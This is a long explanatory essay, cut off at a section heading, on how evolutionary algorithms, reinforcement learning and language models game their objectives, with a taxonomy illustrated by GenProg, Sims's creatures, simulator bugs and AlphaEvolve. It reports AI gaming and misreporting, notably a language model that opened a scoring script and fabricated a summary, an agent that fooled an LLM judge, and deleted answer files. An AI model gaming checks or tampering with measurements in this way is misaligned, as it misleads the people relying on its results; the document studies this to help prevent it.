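# How Evolutionary Algorithms, Reinforcement Learning and Language Models Game Their Objectives: A Taxonomy of Mechanisms

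## Three kinds of optimizer and four ways to game a score

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on an objective as implemented but misses the result its designers wanted. It occurs where an automatic procedure searches for high scores: in evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and select programs or designs; in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to raise a numerical reward; and in the training and use of large language models. Researchers in evolutionary computation shared stories of such behaviour by word of mouth until *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presented 32 surprises from the field, many of them cases of gaming.

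Two of these stories come from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty computer programs by evolution. The user supplies a broken program and a set of tests, and GenProg breeds altered copies until one passes them all. In one trial the program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked that its output was in order. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another trial the tests compared each program's output with correct answers in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code, with nothing to compare against, gave it a perfect score.

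The program that returned an empty list and the one that deleted the answer files were both useless but scored perfectly, and Lehman and colleagues class both as cases of misspecified fitness functions. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), by one of GenProg's creators, instead presents the empty list as a lesson about test quality and the deleted files as a lesson about the test framework. This distinction is worth keeping because better tests would expose the empty list but would do little against a program that deletes the answers to whatever tests it is given. The deletion also gave perfect scores to the other programs in the population, since they all faced the same missing files, whereas returning an empty list helped only the programs that did it.

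Neither case involves an intention to cheat. GenProg makes its changes at random and keeps what scores well. The result counts as gaming because the score rewards something other than the designers' intended goal. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues accordingly blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. They also concede that no objective line separates gaming from welcome ingenuity. Their example of welcome ingenuity is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished experts and was what the designers wanted. In November 2025, the US standards institute NIST took a similar view of tests for language models, holding that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

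Many writers call the same thing reward hacking, but some reserve that term for cases during reinforcement learning, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring function. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats specification gaming as the general failure and reward hacking as a closely related failure that centres on the reward signal or the evaluation machinery.

### How the three optimizers work

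An optimizer is a procedure that changes or selects candidates to raise a score. A candidate is whatever receives the score, such as an evolved program or creature, a rule for controlling a robot, or a model's answer to a question.

Evolution requires copying, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all of them. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *GenProg*, describe how their system does it. GenProg starts from the faulty program, one test that the fault makes it fail, and a handful of tests that it already passes. It runs the tests and notes which statements the failing test executes, since the fault probably lies among them. It then makes a population of 40 variants by deleting one of those statements, inserting after it a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or swapping two statements. It compiles each variant, runs the tests and computes

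fitness = 1 × (ordinary tests passed) + 10 × (bug-revealing tests passed).

A variant that does not compile scores zero, and higher-scoring variants are more likely to become parents. GenProg pairs the parents, swaps everything after a randomly chosen cut point, and mutates again. It repeats this cycle until a variant passes every test or it has run ten generations.

That formula is the fitness function, the score by which an evolutionary algorithm chooses which candidates reproduce. It is all the search has to go on. Take a program with five ordinary tests and one for the bug. Unrepaired, it scores 5. A wrecked variant that fails every ordinary test but survives the one for the bug scores 10, so it outranks the program it came from, and a variant that passes everything scores 15. No step in the loop checks whether the code makes sense. (Some experiments in artificial life have no explicit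 fitness function: programs compete for memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves fastest spread.)

Reinforcement learning usually improves one candidate by trial and error instead of breeding many. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out the cycle that most of its algorithms share. The agent, which is the learning system, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then observes the new state and receives a reward, a single number for how well it is doing. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, nowadays typically a neural network, and training alters the policy so that it collects more reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. A common version discounts the future:

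maximise the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the average is over everything that might happen under the policy, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a thermostat as the simplest example. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy flips the switch at random. Over many episodes, it learns to heat the room when the temperature is low, because that earns reward.

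A language model goes through several kinds of training, and only some of them involve a score that the model can learn to game. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. It then continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that such a model, asked for the capital of France, might continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Instruction tuning applies the same next-token prediction to examples of questions with good answers. The model learns by imitation in both of these stages. Reinforcement learning comes next, where the model is the policy and, in the simplest set-up, a whole answer is a single action.

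The reward may come from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores outputs in place of people. The usual method gives each answer a number r and assumes that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until its scores fit the choices people made. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from its starting version.

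Alternatively, a program can check the answer, for example by testing whether a mathematical result is right or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends these verifiable rewards wherever a task allows them, partly because a learned reward model is an approximation and a policy can exploit its errors. This advice is sensible but has limits, since GenProg's scores also came from automatic tests, and both the empty list and the file deletion got past them.

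R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made verifiable rewards popular. By Lambert's figures, its reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the model it was built on. Reinforcement learning's share of the computing has grown considerably since, so more of what a model does now comes from training to raise a score.

### Gaming during training and gaming in use

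After training, people give the model tasks, often with files and tools, and its parameters normally stay fixed. This allows a kind of gaming that GenProg's variants could not show.

Training-time gaming is behaviour that the optimizer favours because the training score rewards it. Both GenProg cases are examples, as is a pattern in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a language model graded another model's medical answers against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger models checked the criteria for which the grader had newly begun to give credit. With a weak grader, about 39% of that credit was undeserved at the start of training, and the figure rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader's mistakes had raised the reward, so training produced more answers that triggered them.

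Run-time gaming happens when a trained model games a task with no further selection. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings to look for it. In one setting, the model has a list of small jobs, each described in its own file, and one file is empty. The instructions mention that a loose check will confirm that every job has an answer in the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, opened the scoring script, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. The model was not rewarded or changed during the run, and it acted on a description of the score.

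The two are probably connected. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The later model gamed more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits with much of the training having been on code. The comparison can't show how much of the rise comes from a greater tendency to game and how much from greater competence, because the earlier models sometimes got too little done in the harder settings to be able to game them. It also doesn't show that the models gamed their training tasks, since they may have carried over habits learned from solving problems legitimately.

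### Where a score comes from

There are up to four parts between a candidate's behaviour and the score the optimizer receives. In order, they are a written objective, an environment that computes the consequences of the behaviour, a channel that records the outcome, and sometimes a human or learned judge. The evaluator is the code, model or person that turns behaviour into a score, and its work may be spread over several of these parts.

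| Part | GenProg | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written objective | Pass the tests | One point for each step within two degrees of 70°F | Give answers people prefer, or pass the checks |
| Environment | The computer that runs the program | The room, or a simulation of it | Often none for a single answer; for a coding task, the computer it works on |
| Recording channel | Output files, answer files, the count of tests passed | The thermometer and the log of rewards | Test files, scoring code, stored results |
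| Judge | None | None | A person, a reward model or another language model |

Any of the four can fail, and each failure gives a different mechanism. Lambert's thermostat, with some invented additions, can illustrate them all.

Suppose the thermostat trains in a simulated room where switching the heater on and off very fast makes small arithmetic errors add up as warmth. A policy that switches the heater this way will keep the simulated room at 70°F on almost no fuel, but it would leave a real room freezing. This is a bug exploit, in which the candidate scores well because the simulator computes a false result.

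An optimizer exploits an objective loophole when it scores well because the objective, though correctly computed, omits something the designers wanted. Even in a flawless simulation, a policy that turns the heater on and off every few seconds might hold the room at 70°F but wear the heater out in a month. It would still score well because the designers left wear out of the reward. Such omissions are hard to avoid altogether. The retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen et al., 2025) points out that tests specify only part of what a program should do. It is therefore always possible to construct a program that passes the tests but fails the full, unwritten specification, though a given search may not find one.

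Measurement tampering is scoring well by changing the tests, files, sensors or code that produce or store the score. Whether a candidate can do this depends on its reach, meaning which parts of the scoring process its actions can affect. A thermostat that also controlled a warm-air vent could point the vent at the thermometer, but one that controlled only a heater switch could not. Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers commonly assume a candidate cannot affect its own task specification, which is true in a sealed simulator but was not true for GenProg. Lehman and colleagues trace the deleted files to a version of GenProg that evolved assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor runs. *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) describes this version. Its mutations had no safety checks, so a variant could execute almost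 anything. Schulte and colleagues therefore ran the tests inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shields the real one. This protects what is outside the virtual machine, but a candidate can still reach any answer files stored inside it.

The last way to game a score is rater exploitation, which means scoring well by getting a person, or a model of a person, to misjudge the result. If an occupant replaces the thermometer and rates the room's comfort every evening, and the thermostat can choose the number on its display, showing 70°F in a chilly room might earn better ratings than heating it would. This differs from tampering because the occupant's rating is recorded exactly as given.

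### The repair test

Real cases are less clear-cut than the thermostat examples. The repair test sorts them by which part of the scoring process someone would have to fix so that the behaviour no longer raised the score.

The sorting program's empty list is an objective loophole. The environment worked correctly, since the computer ran the program as written and the program did return an empty list. The recording was also accurate, because the test looked for numbers out of order and found none. The fault was in the objective, which didn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Adding that requirement would stop the empty list from passing, and Weimer reports that adding tests did produce a better repair.

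In the case of the deleted files, the written objective was sound, because it asked for what the experimenters wanted, which was output that matched the correct answers. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because a candidate could have deleted those answer files too. The fix is to store the files where a candidate cannot alter them, so the case counts as measurement tampering.

Correcting the test code so that it no longer treated a missing file as a perfect match would have been just as effective at stopping the deletion from improving the score. The verdict still stands, because the comparison code is itself part of the recording channel. That fix would also be narrow, since a candidate with the same access could empty the answer file instead of deleting it, print nothing, and match it exactly. When several repairs would work, the informative one is the one that also stops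 the obvious variations on the trick.

The test also works for learned judges. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, used its automatic verifier as the reward in some training experiments. On certain search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the language model acting as judge and let wrong answers pass. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped the exploit. Because this fix repaired the judge, the case counts as rater exploitation, even though no human was fooled.

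An optimizer may keep using a trick after it stops raising the score. In an evolving population, the trick usually disappears because variants that rely on it lose their place to variants that don't. A language model in use isn't under this selection pressure, so it may keep trying the trick. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends that reports of gaming state whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. It also advises against combining different mechanisms into a single rate. A model that edits its tests and a model that flatters its grader could have the same rate of gaming, but fixing them would involve different parts of the system.

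## Exploiting simulator bugs and numerical errors

Researchers usually evolve creatures and robot controllers in simulation, because evolution needs many trials and a physics simulator can run much faster than real time. But a simulator only approximates physics, and Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution sometimes amplifies small flaws in the approximation. A candidate that happens to exploit a flaw scores well and leaves more offspring, and the offspring that exploit it more score even higher.

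### Free energy from time steps

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from connected blocks. Small neural networks applied forces at the joints and evolved along with the creatures' bodies. When Sims selected for swimming, some creatures quickly twitched small body parts and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. The energy came from errors in how the simulator moved time forward.

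A computer can't follow a motion continuously, so it jumps ahead by a short time step, h, and works out where everything should be. Sims's simulator at first used the simplest rule for this, Euler's method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step:

new position = old position + h × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + h × old acceleration

A weight bouncing on a spring shows the trouble with this rule. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity, and w the frequency of the bounce in radians per second (a full cycle is about 6.3 radians). The spring gives the weight an acceleration of −w²x, and the energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + w²x²). On a real spring without friction, this total never changes. After one Euler step it is

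½[(v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)²] = (1 + h²w²) × ½(v² + w²x²).

Multiplying out the squares on the left gives two terms in xv, which cancel, and two terms in h², which are never negative. The simulated weight therefore gains energy at every step.

Suppose someone pulls the weight out by one unit and lets go, with w = 50 per second and h = 0.01 seconds. The energy at the start is 1,250 units, all of it in the stretched spring. One step later the weight has a velocity of −25, which adds 312.5 units of kinetic energy. But the rule moved the weight using its old velocity, which was zero, so the spring is still fully stretched and holds all 1,250 units. The total is now 1,562.5 units, and the 25% increase is entirely numerical error.

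This effect is much stronger at higher speeds. With the same time step and w = 10, or about one and a half bounces a second, the energy grows by 1% per step, or about 2.7 times over a second. With w = 50, or eight bounces a second, it grows about 9 times in a tenth of a second. Moving five times as fast therefore makes the energy build up more than 20 times as quickly. A twitching limb on one of Sims's creatures also reverses direction repeatedly, though the creatures were not springs and water slowed them down. Drag could easily cancel the energy gained from a slow stroke, but a fast twitch could add energy faster than drag removed it, and small parts are the easiest to twitch fast.

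Halving the time step h only roughly halves the rate at which energy builds up, and it doubles the computing. Another remedy, which needs less computing, is to calculate the new velocity first and use it to update the position. For the spring, the energy then fluctuates slightly but doesn't grow, provided hw is less than 2. Lehman and colleagues don't say which remedy Sims chose. Once the simulator no longer created energy, evolution produced many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

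Sims's jumping creatures exploited a fault in how the simulator handled collisions. When the corners of two body parts met in a certain way, the fault threw the whole creature into the air. A creature shouldn't be able to lift itself by knocking its limbs together, because two parts of the same body push on each other equally and in opposite directions.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells, using a simulator that saved computing time by adjusting the time step to the robot. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Over the generations, the robots shrank to only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor.

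A real floor pushes back from first contact and absorbs at least as much energy from a falling object as it later returns. The simulated floor started pushing only once the cell was inside it, so it gave the cell more energy than it had absorbed. Longer time steps make this much worse. Suppose the floor behaves like a spring and a cell hits it at 1 metre per second. The cell can sink up to 1 millimetre before the floor reacts if the time step is a thousandth of a second, and up to 1 centimetre if it is a hundredth. The energy in a spring depends on the square of its compression, so the longer step can release up to 100 times as much.

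In this case, the robot's body determined how accurately the simulator modeled it. The team increased the damping at ground contact, changed how the time step was calculated and raised the minimum size of a robot. Raising the minimum size alone would have kept robots away from the conditions that cause the fault, but left the fault in place.

### Overflowing numbers and glitching games

Sims's swimmers built up their advantage from many small errors, but a single large error can be enough, as Robert Feldt found in 1997 while trying to evolve control software for landing aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the system slows it by applying pressure to the drums. Feldt wanted a quick, smooth stop that put little stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, although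 the problem had looked hard enough to take many generations. The evolutionary algorithm seemed to be free of bugs, so Feldt suspected the simulator.

Feldt's evolved controllers exploited an overflow error, in which a number too large for the memory that stores it wraps around. An unsigned 16-bit integer, for example, can hold values from 0 to 65,535, so adding 1 to 65,535 gives 0. The controllers produced forces so large that the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero. The simulation then registered no strain and gave a perfect score to forces that should have scored very badly.

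Lehman and colleagues title the story "Floating Point Overflow", but whole-number arithmetic seems a more likely cause. Floating-point numbers, the format that computers normally use for fractions, usually overflow to a special value for infinity, while whole numbers can roll over to zero. The accident led Feldt to theories about using evolution to find bugs in software and to refine what engineers know about their requirements. This work later gained recognition as an early part of search-based software engineering.

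A team at the University of Freiburg trained a neural network to play the Atari game Q\*bert from the pixels on the screen. They used evolution strategies, a decades-old method that makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores them all and shifts the network towards the alterations that did well. The network found two bugs. In one, which was already known, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and collects the points for the kill, but the game fails to deduct a life for the player's fall. The network could repeat this until the run reached its limit of 100,000 frames.

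The other bug was previously unknown, even to the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version. If the player completes the first level in a particular sequence, the game doesn't move on to the second. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the player collects huge numbers of points by wandering around. This raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter rolls over after 99,999, so the researchers presumably added up the points themselves. Unlike Feldt's overflow, the rollover played no part in the exploit.

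Whether this counts as gaming is debatable, since the task was to score points and the network scored them. Krakovna and colleagues argue that it depends on why someone is training the system. A strange route to a high score is a good sign if the purpose is to test how well an algorithm can pursue a given objective, but a failure if the purpose is to get a particular result, such as skilful play through the levels of Q\*bert. The behaviour counts as a bug exploit under the repair test, because preventing it would mean fixing the game's code. Rewriting the objective to exclude blinking platforms would prevent the network from exploiting only that one glitch.

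In NERO, a game released in 2005, robots evolve while people play, and players put up walls to train them to find their way around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls and over the top. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial engine that ran the game's physics. Once the developers prevented this, the robots went around the walls.

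### Reinforcement learning and learned simulators

Simulator bugs exist regardless of the training method, so reinforcement learning should find them too. In one frequently shown example, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues take the example from a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet and class it as exploiting simulator bugs, but they don't say how the robot was trained, so it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

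OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, also from 2019, are a firmer example, since reinforcement learning did train them. In a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes, hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to look over the shelter walls. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator applied that force even when they were off the ground. An agent on top of a box could therefore grip the box and push both of them along, which is impossible with a real box. In other runs, hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, leaving the seekers with nothing to climb.

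People wrote all of the simulators described so far, but a neural network can also learn to imitate an environment from recordings, and a policy can then train inside the imitation. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber did this with a game in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters. Their controller found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from firing and made fireballs disappear as they formed. It survived for a very long time in the imitation but did badly in the actual game. Making the imitation more random helped, because a trick that depends on a precise error then fails too often to be useful.

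Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller with an evolution strategy, although writers often mention this result alongside reinforcement learning and the task is a standard one for that field. The case adds a source of errors that nobody programmed. A learned simulator is reliable only near the situations in its recordings, and a search for high scores tends to favor controllers that leave those situations.

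Krakovna and colleagues argue that such failures can also happen outside simulators, because the underlying problem is a false assumption about the environment, and simulator bugs are only one example. They give the hypothetical case of a system that optimises traffic. Its designers might assume, without thinking about it, that the software routing the traffic has no bugs or security holes, and a capable enough system could find and use any that exist. The argument is sound, but the consequences differ, since a simulated walker that slides on hooked legs will simply fall over when someone builds it, while exploiting a bug in real routing software would have real effects.

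### AlphaEvolve and approximate mathematics

Programs that check mathematical constructions can have the same faults as physics simulators, since they also round numbers and test only a sample of points. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that combines evolutionary search with a language model, has exposed several such faults. The language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator supplied by the user runs and scores each new version.

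*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, most of which ask for an object with some extreme property. The system matched the best known result for most of the problems and improved on it for several. The paper also describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions.

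Their usual method is especially likely to exploit errors in the evaluator. Each evolved program searches for a construction within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, instead of writing one down directly, and receives the score of the best one it finds. One call to the language model can thus start a search through millions of constructions. If the evaluator overrates even a tiny fraction of them, the search has a good chance of finding one.

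One of the problems comes from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. The team asked AlphaEvolve to find a counterexample, which would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Mathematicians had already found polygons in which every vertex has three.

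Computers usually store distances as rounded numbers, so a program that checks whether distances are equal normally accepts a very small difference. The first version of the evaluator did this, and AlphaEvolve promptly placed many of the vertices at almost the same point. A simple example shows why this works: four points clustered at the top of a circle of diameter 1 and four more at the bottom form a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others, on the opposite side, at nearly the same distance. If each cluster is a millionth of a unit wide, the distances agree to within a trillionth. If each is a hundred-millionth wide, the differences are too small for standard double-precision numbers to register reliably, so even an evaluator that required exact equality could accept the polygon.

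Georgiev and colleagues responded by changing the score. They fixed the polygon's diameter at 1. For each vertex, they took the four most nearly equal distances, measured how far these strayed from their average, and divided that error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. With the eight points, making the clusters ten times tighter reduces the error about a hundredfold, but it also reduces the squared side length a hundredfold, so the score doesn't improve. With this change, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distances, but none in which every vertex has four.

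A different kind of approximation caused trouble in the first problem the team tried, which was to find how large a certain ratio can be for a function f. The numerator measures how much f overlaps with a copy of itself, shifted by whichever amount between 0 and 1 gives the least overlap. The denominator is the square of the total area under f (ignoring sign). Mathematicians had proved that the largest possible ratio lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the evaluator's method of estimating areas and got "impossibly high scores".

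To estimate the area under a curve, a program typically measures the curve's height at a number of points and assumes that it doesn't change sharply between them. Suppose a curve has a height of 1 within 0.001 of every multiple of 0.1 and is zero everywhere else. Its area between 0 and 1 is 0.02, but a program that samples only at multiples of 0.1 would measure a height of 1 every time and report an area of about 1, which is fifty times too large. When a score is one area divided by another, a candidate can raise it by making the program overestimate the numerator or miss part of the denominator between sample points.

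Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are flat on intervals of a fixed width. This would remove the opportunity to exploit numerical errors, because a finite number of sums gives the exact answer. The area under a step function is the sum of each step's width times its height. The function's overlap with a shifted copy changes linearly between one whole-step shift and the next, so the smallest overlap must occur at a whole-step shift, as long as the steps divide the range evenly. Step functions had helped the team improve on earlier results in closely related problems.

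The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of shifts and rotations. The evaluator computed the largest sofa that could follow this path by starting with a shape that filled the corridor and removing any part that left the corridor on the way. An evaluator that checked only the listed positions could miss a piece of the sofa passing through the wall as it moved from one position to the next, just as Cheney's simulator missed cells sinking into the floor.

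For a three-dimensional version with two turns, the team therefore broke the path into very small movements and counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. The best sofa had a proven volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs. A less strict measurement put its volume at an estimated 1.84.

For other problems, the team added safeguards in advance. One problem was to find how many identical, infinitely long cylinders can all touch one another. Nearly parallel cylinders might meet only at an immense distance, where rounding errors are hard to control, so the evaluator required all contacts to be inside a cube with sides of 100. AlphaEvolve then found an arrangement of seven with only a minute error, which agrees with an earlier proof that seven is possible. With eight, the error never fell below 0.003.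 This is reassuring, because an evaluator with an exploitable tolerance would probably have accepted eight as well.

### Exact and interval arithmetic

Guards like these deal only with exploits someone has thought of. A more general fix is to avoid rounding by using exact rational arithmetic, which stores every number as a fraction of two whole numbers. 1/10 + 2/10 is then exactly 3/10, whereas in double-precision arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. Distances usually involve square roots, which fractions can't express in general, but two distances are equal exactly when their squares are. If a polygon's vertices have rational coordinates, a program can compare the squared distances without error, so clustering the points gains nothing.

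Besides slowing the computation, this rules out shapes that don't have fractional coordinates, such as equilateral triangles in the plane. Georgiev and colleagues ran into the same limitation in a problem about how often points and lines can meet. Rounding makes it impossible to confirm that a point lies exactly on a line, so they restricted the points to a whole-number grid and the lines to fractional slopes. They acknowledge that some arrangements of points and lines can't exist on such a grid, so the search could never have found them.

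Exact scoring can also leave a search without guidance. Almost no polygon has four vertices exactly equidistant from another vertex, so nearly all candidates would score zero, and the scores wouldn't show which were closer to a solution. AlphaEvolve works best when scores can improve gradually. This is a good reason to repair the approximate score, as the team did for the polygons, and use exact arithmetic only to check the final answer.

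Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding errors while keeping some of the speed of calculating with rounded numbers. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit that are certain to contain the true value, always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. It can also handle a whole range of inputs at once, which is useful for conditions that have to hold everywhere. Georgiev and colleagues identify such conditions as a source of leaks, because evaluators often check them only at selected points.

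Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and a candidate proposes

f(x) = (x − 0.55)² − 0.001.

An evaluator that checks for negative values only at multiples of 0.1 will accept f(x) = (x − 0.55)² − 0.001, because f is 0.0015 at x = 0.5 and x = 0.6 and larger at all other multiples. But at x = 0.55, f is −0.001. Interval arithmetic bounds f over the whole interval from 0.5 to 0.6. On that interval, x − 0.55 lies between −0.05 and 0.05, its square lies between 0 and 0.0025, and f therefore lies between −0.001 and 0.0015. Since this range includes negative values, a strict evaluator rejects the candidate or splits the interval into smaller pieces and checks each one.

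A strict evaluator will sometimes reject a good candidate because the bounds on its values are too wide, but it won't accept a bad one. Interval arithmetic can prove that two distances differ, but it generally can't prove that they are equal, because the bounds always have some width. Problems like the polygon therefore need exact arithmetic or a mathematical argument.

A numerical tolerance is safe if every solution it accepts can be adjusted into an exact one. One problem was to fit as many equal, non-overlapping spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, with all of them touching it. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, in which the total overlap was tiny but not necessarily zero. Georgiev and colleagues could accept it because simple mathematical results show that an arrangement with so little overlap can be adjusted into one with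 none. Nobody had such a guarantee for the clustered polygons, where it might be impossible to make the distances exactly equal by moving the points slightly.

For one problem the team used both kinds of evaluator, a fast one with rounded numbers that they describe as leaky, and a slower, more reliable one with rational numbers. It is natural to search with the fast one and certify the results with the slow one. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) did this for a central question in computer science, how quickly the work of multiplying two n × n matrices has to grow with n. The work grows roughly as n^ω, and the best proven upper limit on ω had been 2.371339.

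Finding a better limit meant adjusting about 7 million parameters while satisfying a set of constraints. Dupont and colleagues wrote an optimisation program for this, had AlphaEvolve improve it, and ran it with ordinary rounded numbers. They then converted the result to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. Logarithms can't generally be written as fractions, so they replaced each one with a slightly higher or lower fraction, whichever made the constraints harder to meet. The new limit, 2.371177, held up under the exact calculation. It improves on the old one by only 0.00016, so a small error could have produced a false improvement. They report no attempt to exploit rounding, and because of the final check, their theorem would hold even if there had been one.

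A final exact check protects the published result but not the search. If the fast evaluator has a serious flaw, the population may fill up with candidates that exploit it, and the exact check will reject all of them after the computation has been done. The polygon score therefore needed fixing even though no mathematician would have accepted a clustered polygon as a counterexample.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, lists "floating-point edge cases" among the ways a program can get an artificially high score. It recommends deterministic evaluation with fixed random seeds, then testing the winners on data that the search didn't use. These precautions help against lucky scores and leaked test data, but they do little about rounding errors. A deterministic evaluator makes the same numerical error every time. New data will reveal the error only if the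 exploit depends on the old data, and a polygon with clustered vertices doesn't depend on data. Recalculating the winner's score with exact arithmetic would catch the error.

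## Exploiting loopholes in the stated objective

Even when a perfect simulator and exact arithmetic ensure that the score is computed correctly, a candidate can score well without providing something the designers wanted if the formula leaves it out. Lehman and colleagues think such omissions are probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises its users, partly because a loophole is often easier to reach than the intended result.

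### Falling towers and sleeping programs

Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that moved over land, and measured their fitness as average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for useful limbs or snake-like crawling, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

When a rigid pole tips over about its foot, its midpoint moves sideways by half the pole's height. A 10-metre pole therefore covers 5 metres, an average of 0.5 metres per second over the ten seconds, and a 20-metre pole averages twice as much. The energy came from the starting position, since the simulation stood every creature upright, which gave the tallest ones the most energy. The simulator computed the fall correctly and the score measured the velocity correctly, but the formula didn't require the creature to move by its own effort.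 Sims closed the loophole by giving each creature time to fall over before scoring began.

Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump in a different simulator, and needed more than one attempt to define a jump. His first fitness function was the maximum height of the creature's centre of gravity. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes produced a tall tower that stood still. A motionless tower 40 cm high has its centre of gravity at about 20 cm, which a small creature could reach only with an excellent jump.

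Krcah then scored each creature by how high its initially lowest block rose, so a motionless tower earned nothing. Some of the new creatures were nevertheless extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times better. Each had a head made of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. At the start, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot did reach the height measured, so this score was correct too.

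Measuring how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting height would stop both kinds of tower from scoring. But a long creature that started folded up could then score by standing up. Each definition describes something that happens in a normal jump but that a creature can also achieve in other ways.

GenProg's empty list exploited the same kind of loophole, correctly passing a test for numbers out of order because it contained no numbers. In another GenProg project, the experimenters limited how much processor time a candidate could use, to stop runaway programs. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. The measurement was correct, but the experimenters had presumably wanted programs that finished. A limit on elapsed time would have caught these programs.

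Other objectives omit requirements that experts find too obvious to write down. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two families of designs previously considered probably optimal. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was a standard geological measure of how well the waves aligned. The evolved layouts scored very well, but an expert immediately dismissed them as impossible.

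The loophole can also be in the examples used to compute the score. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could choose correctly every time by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. Randomising the order solved the problem.

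### The circling boat and the flipped block

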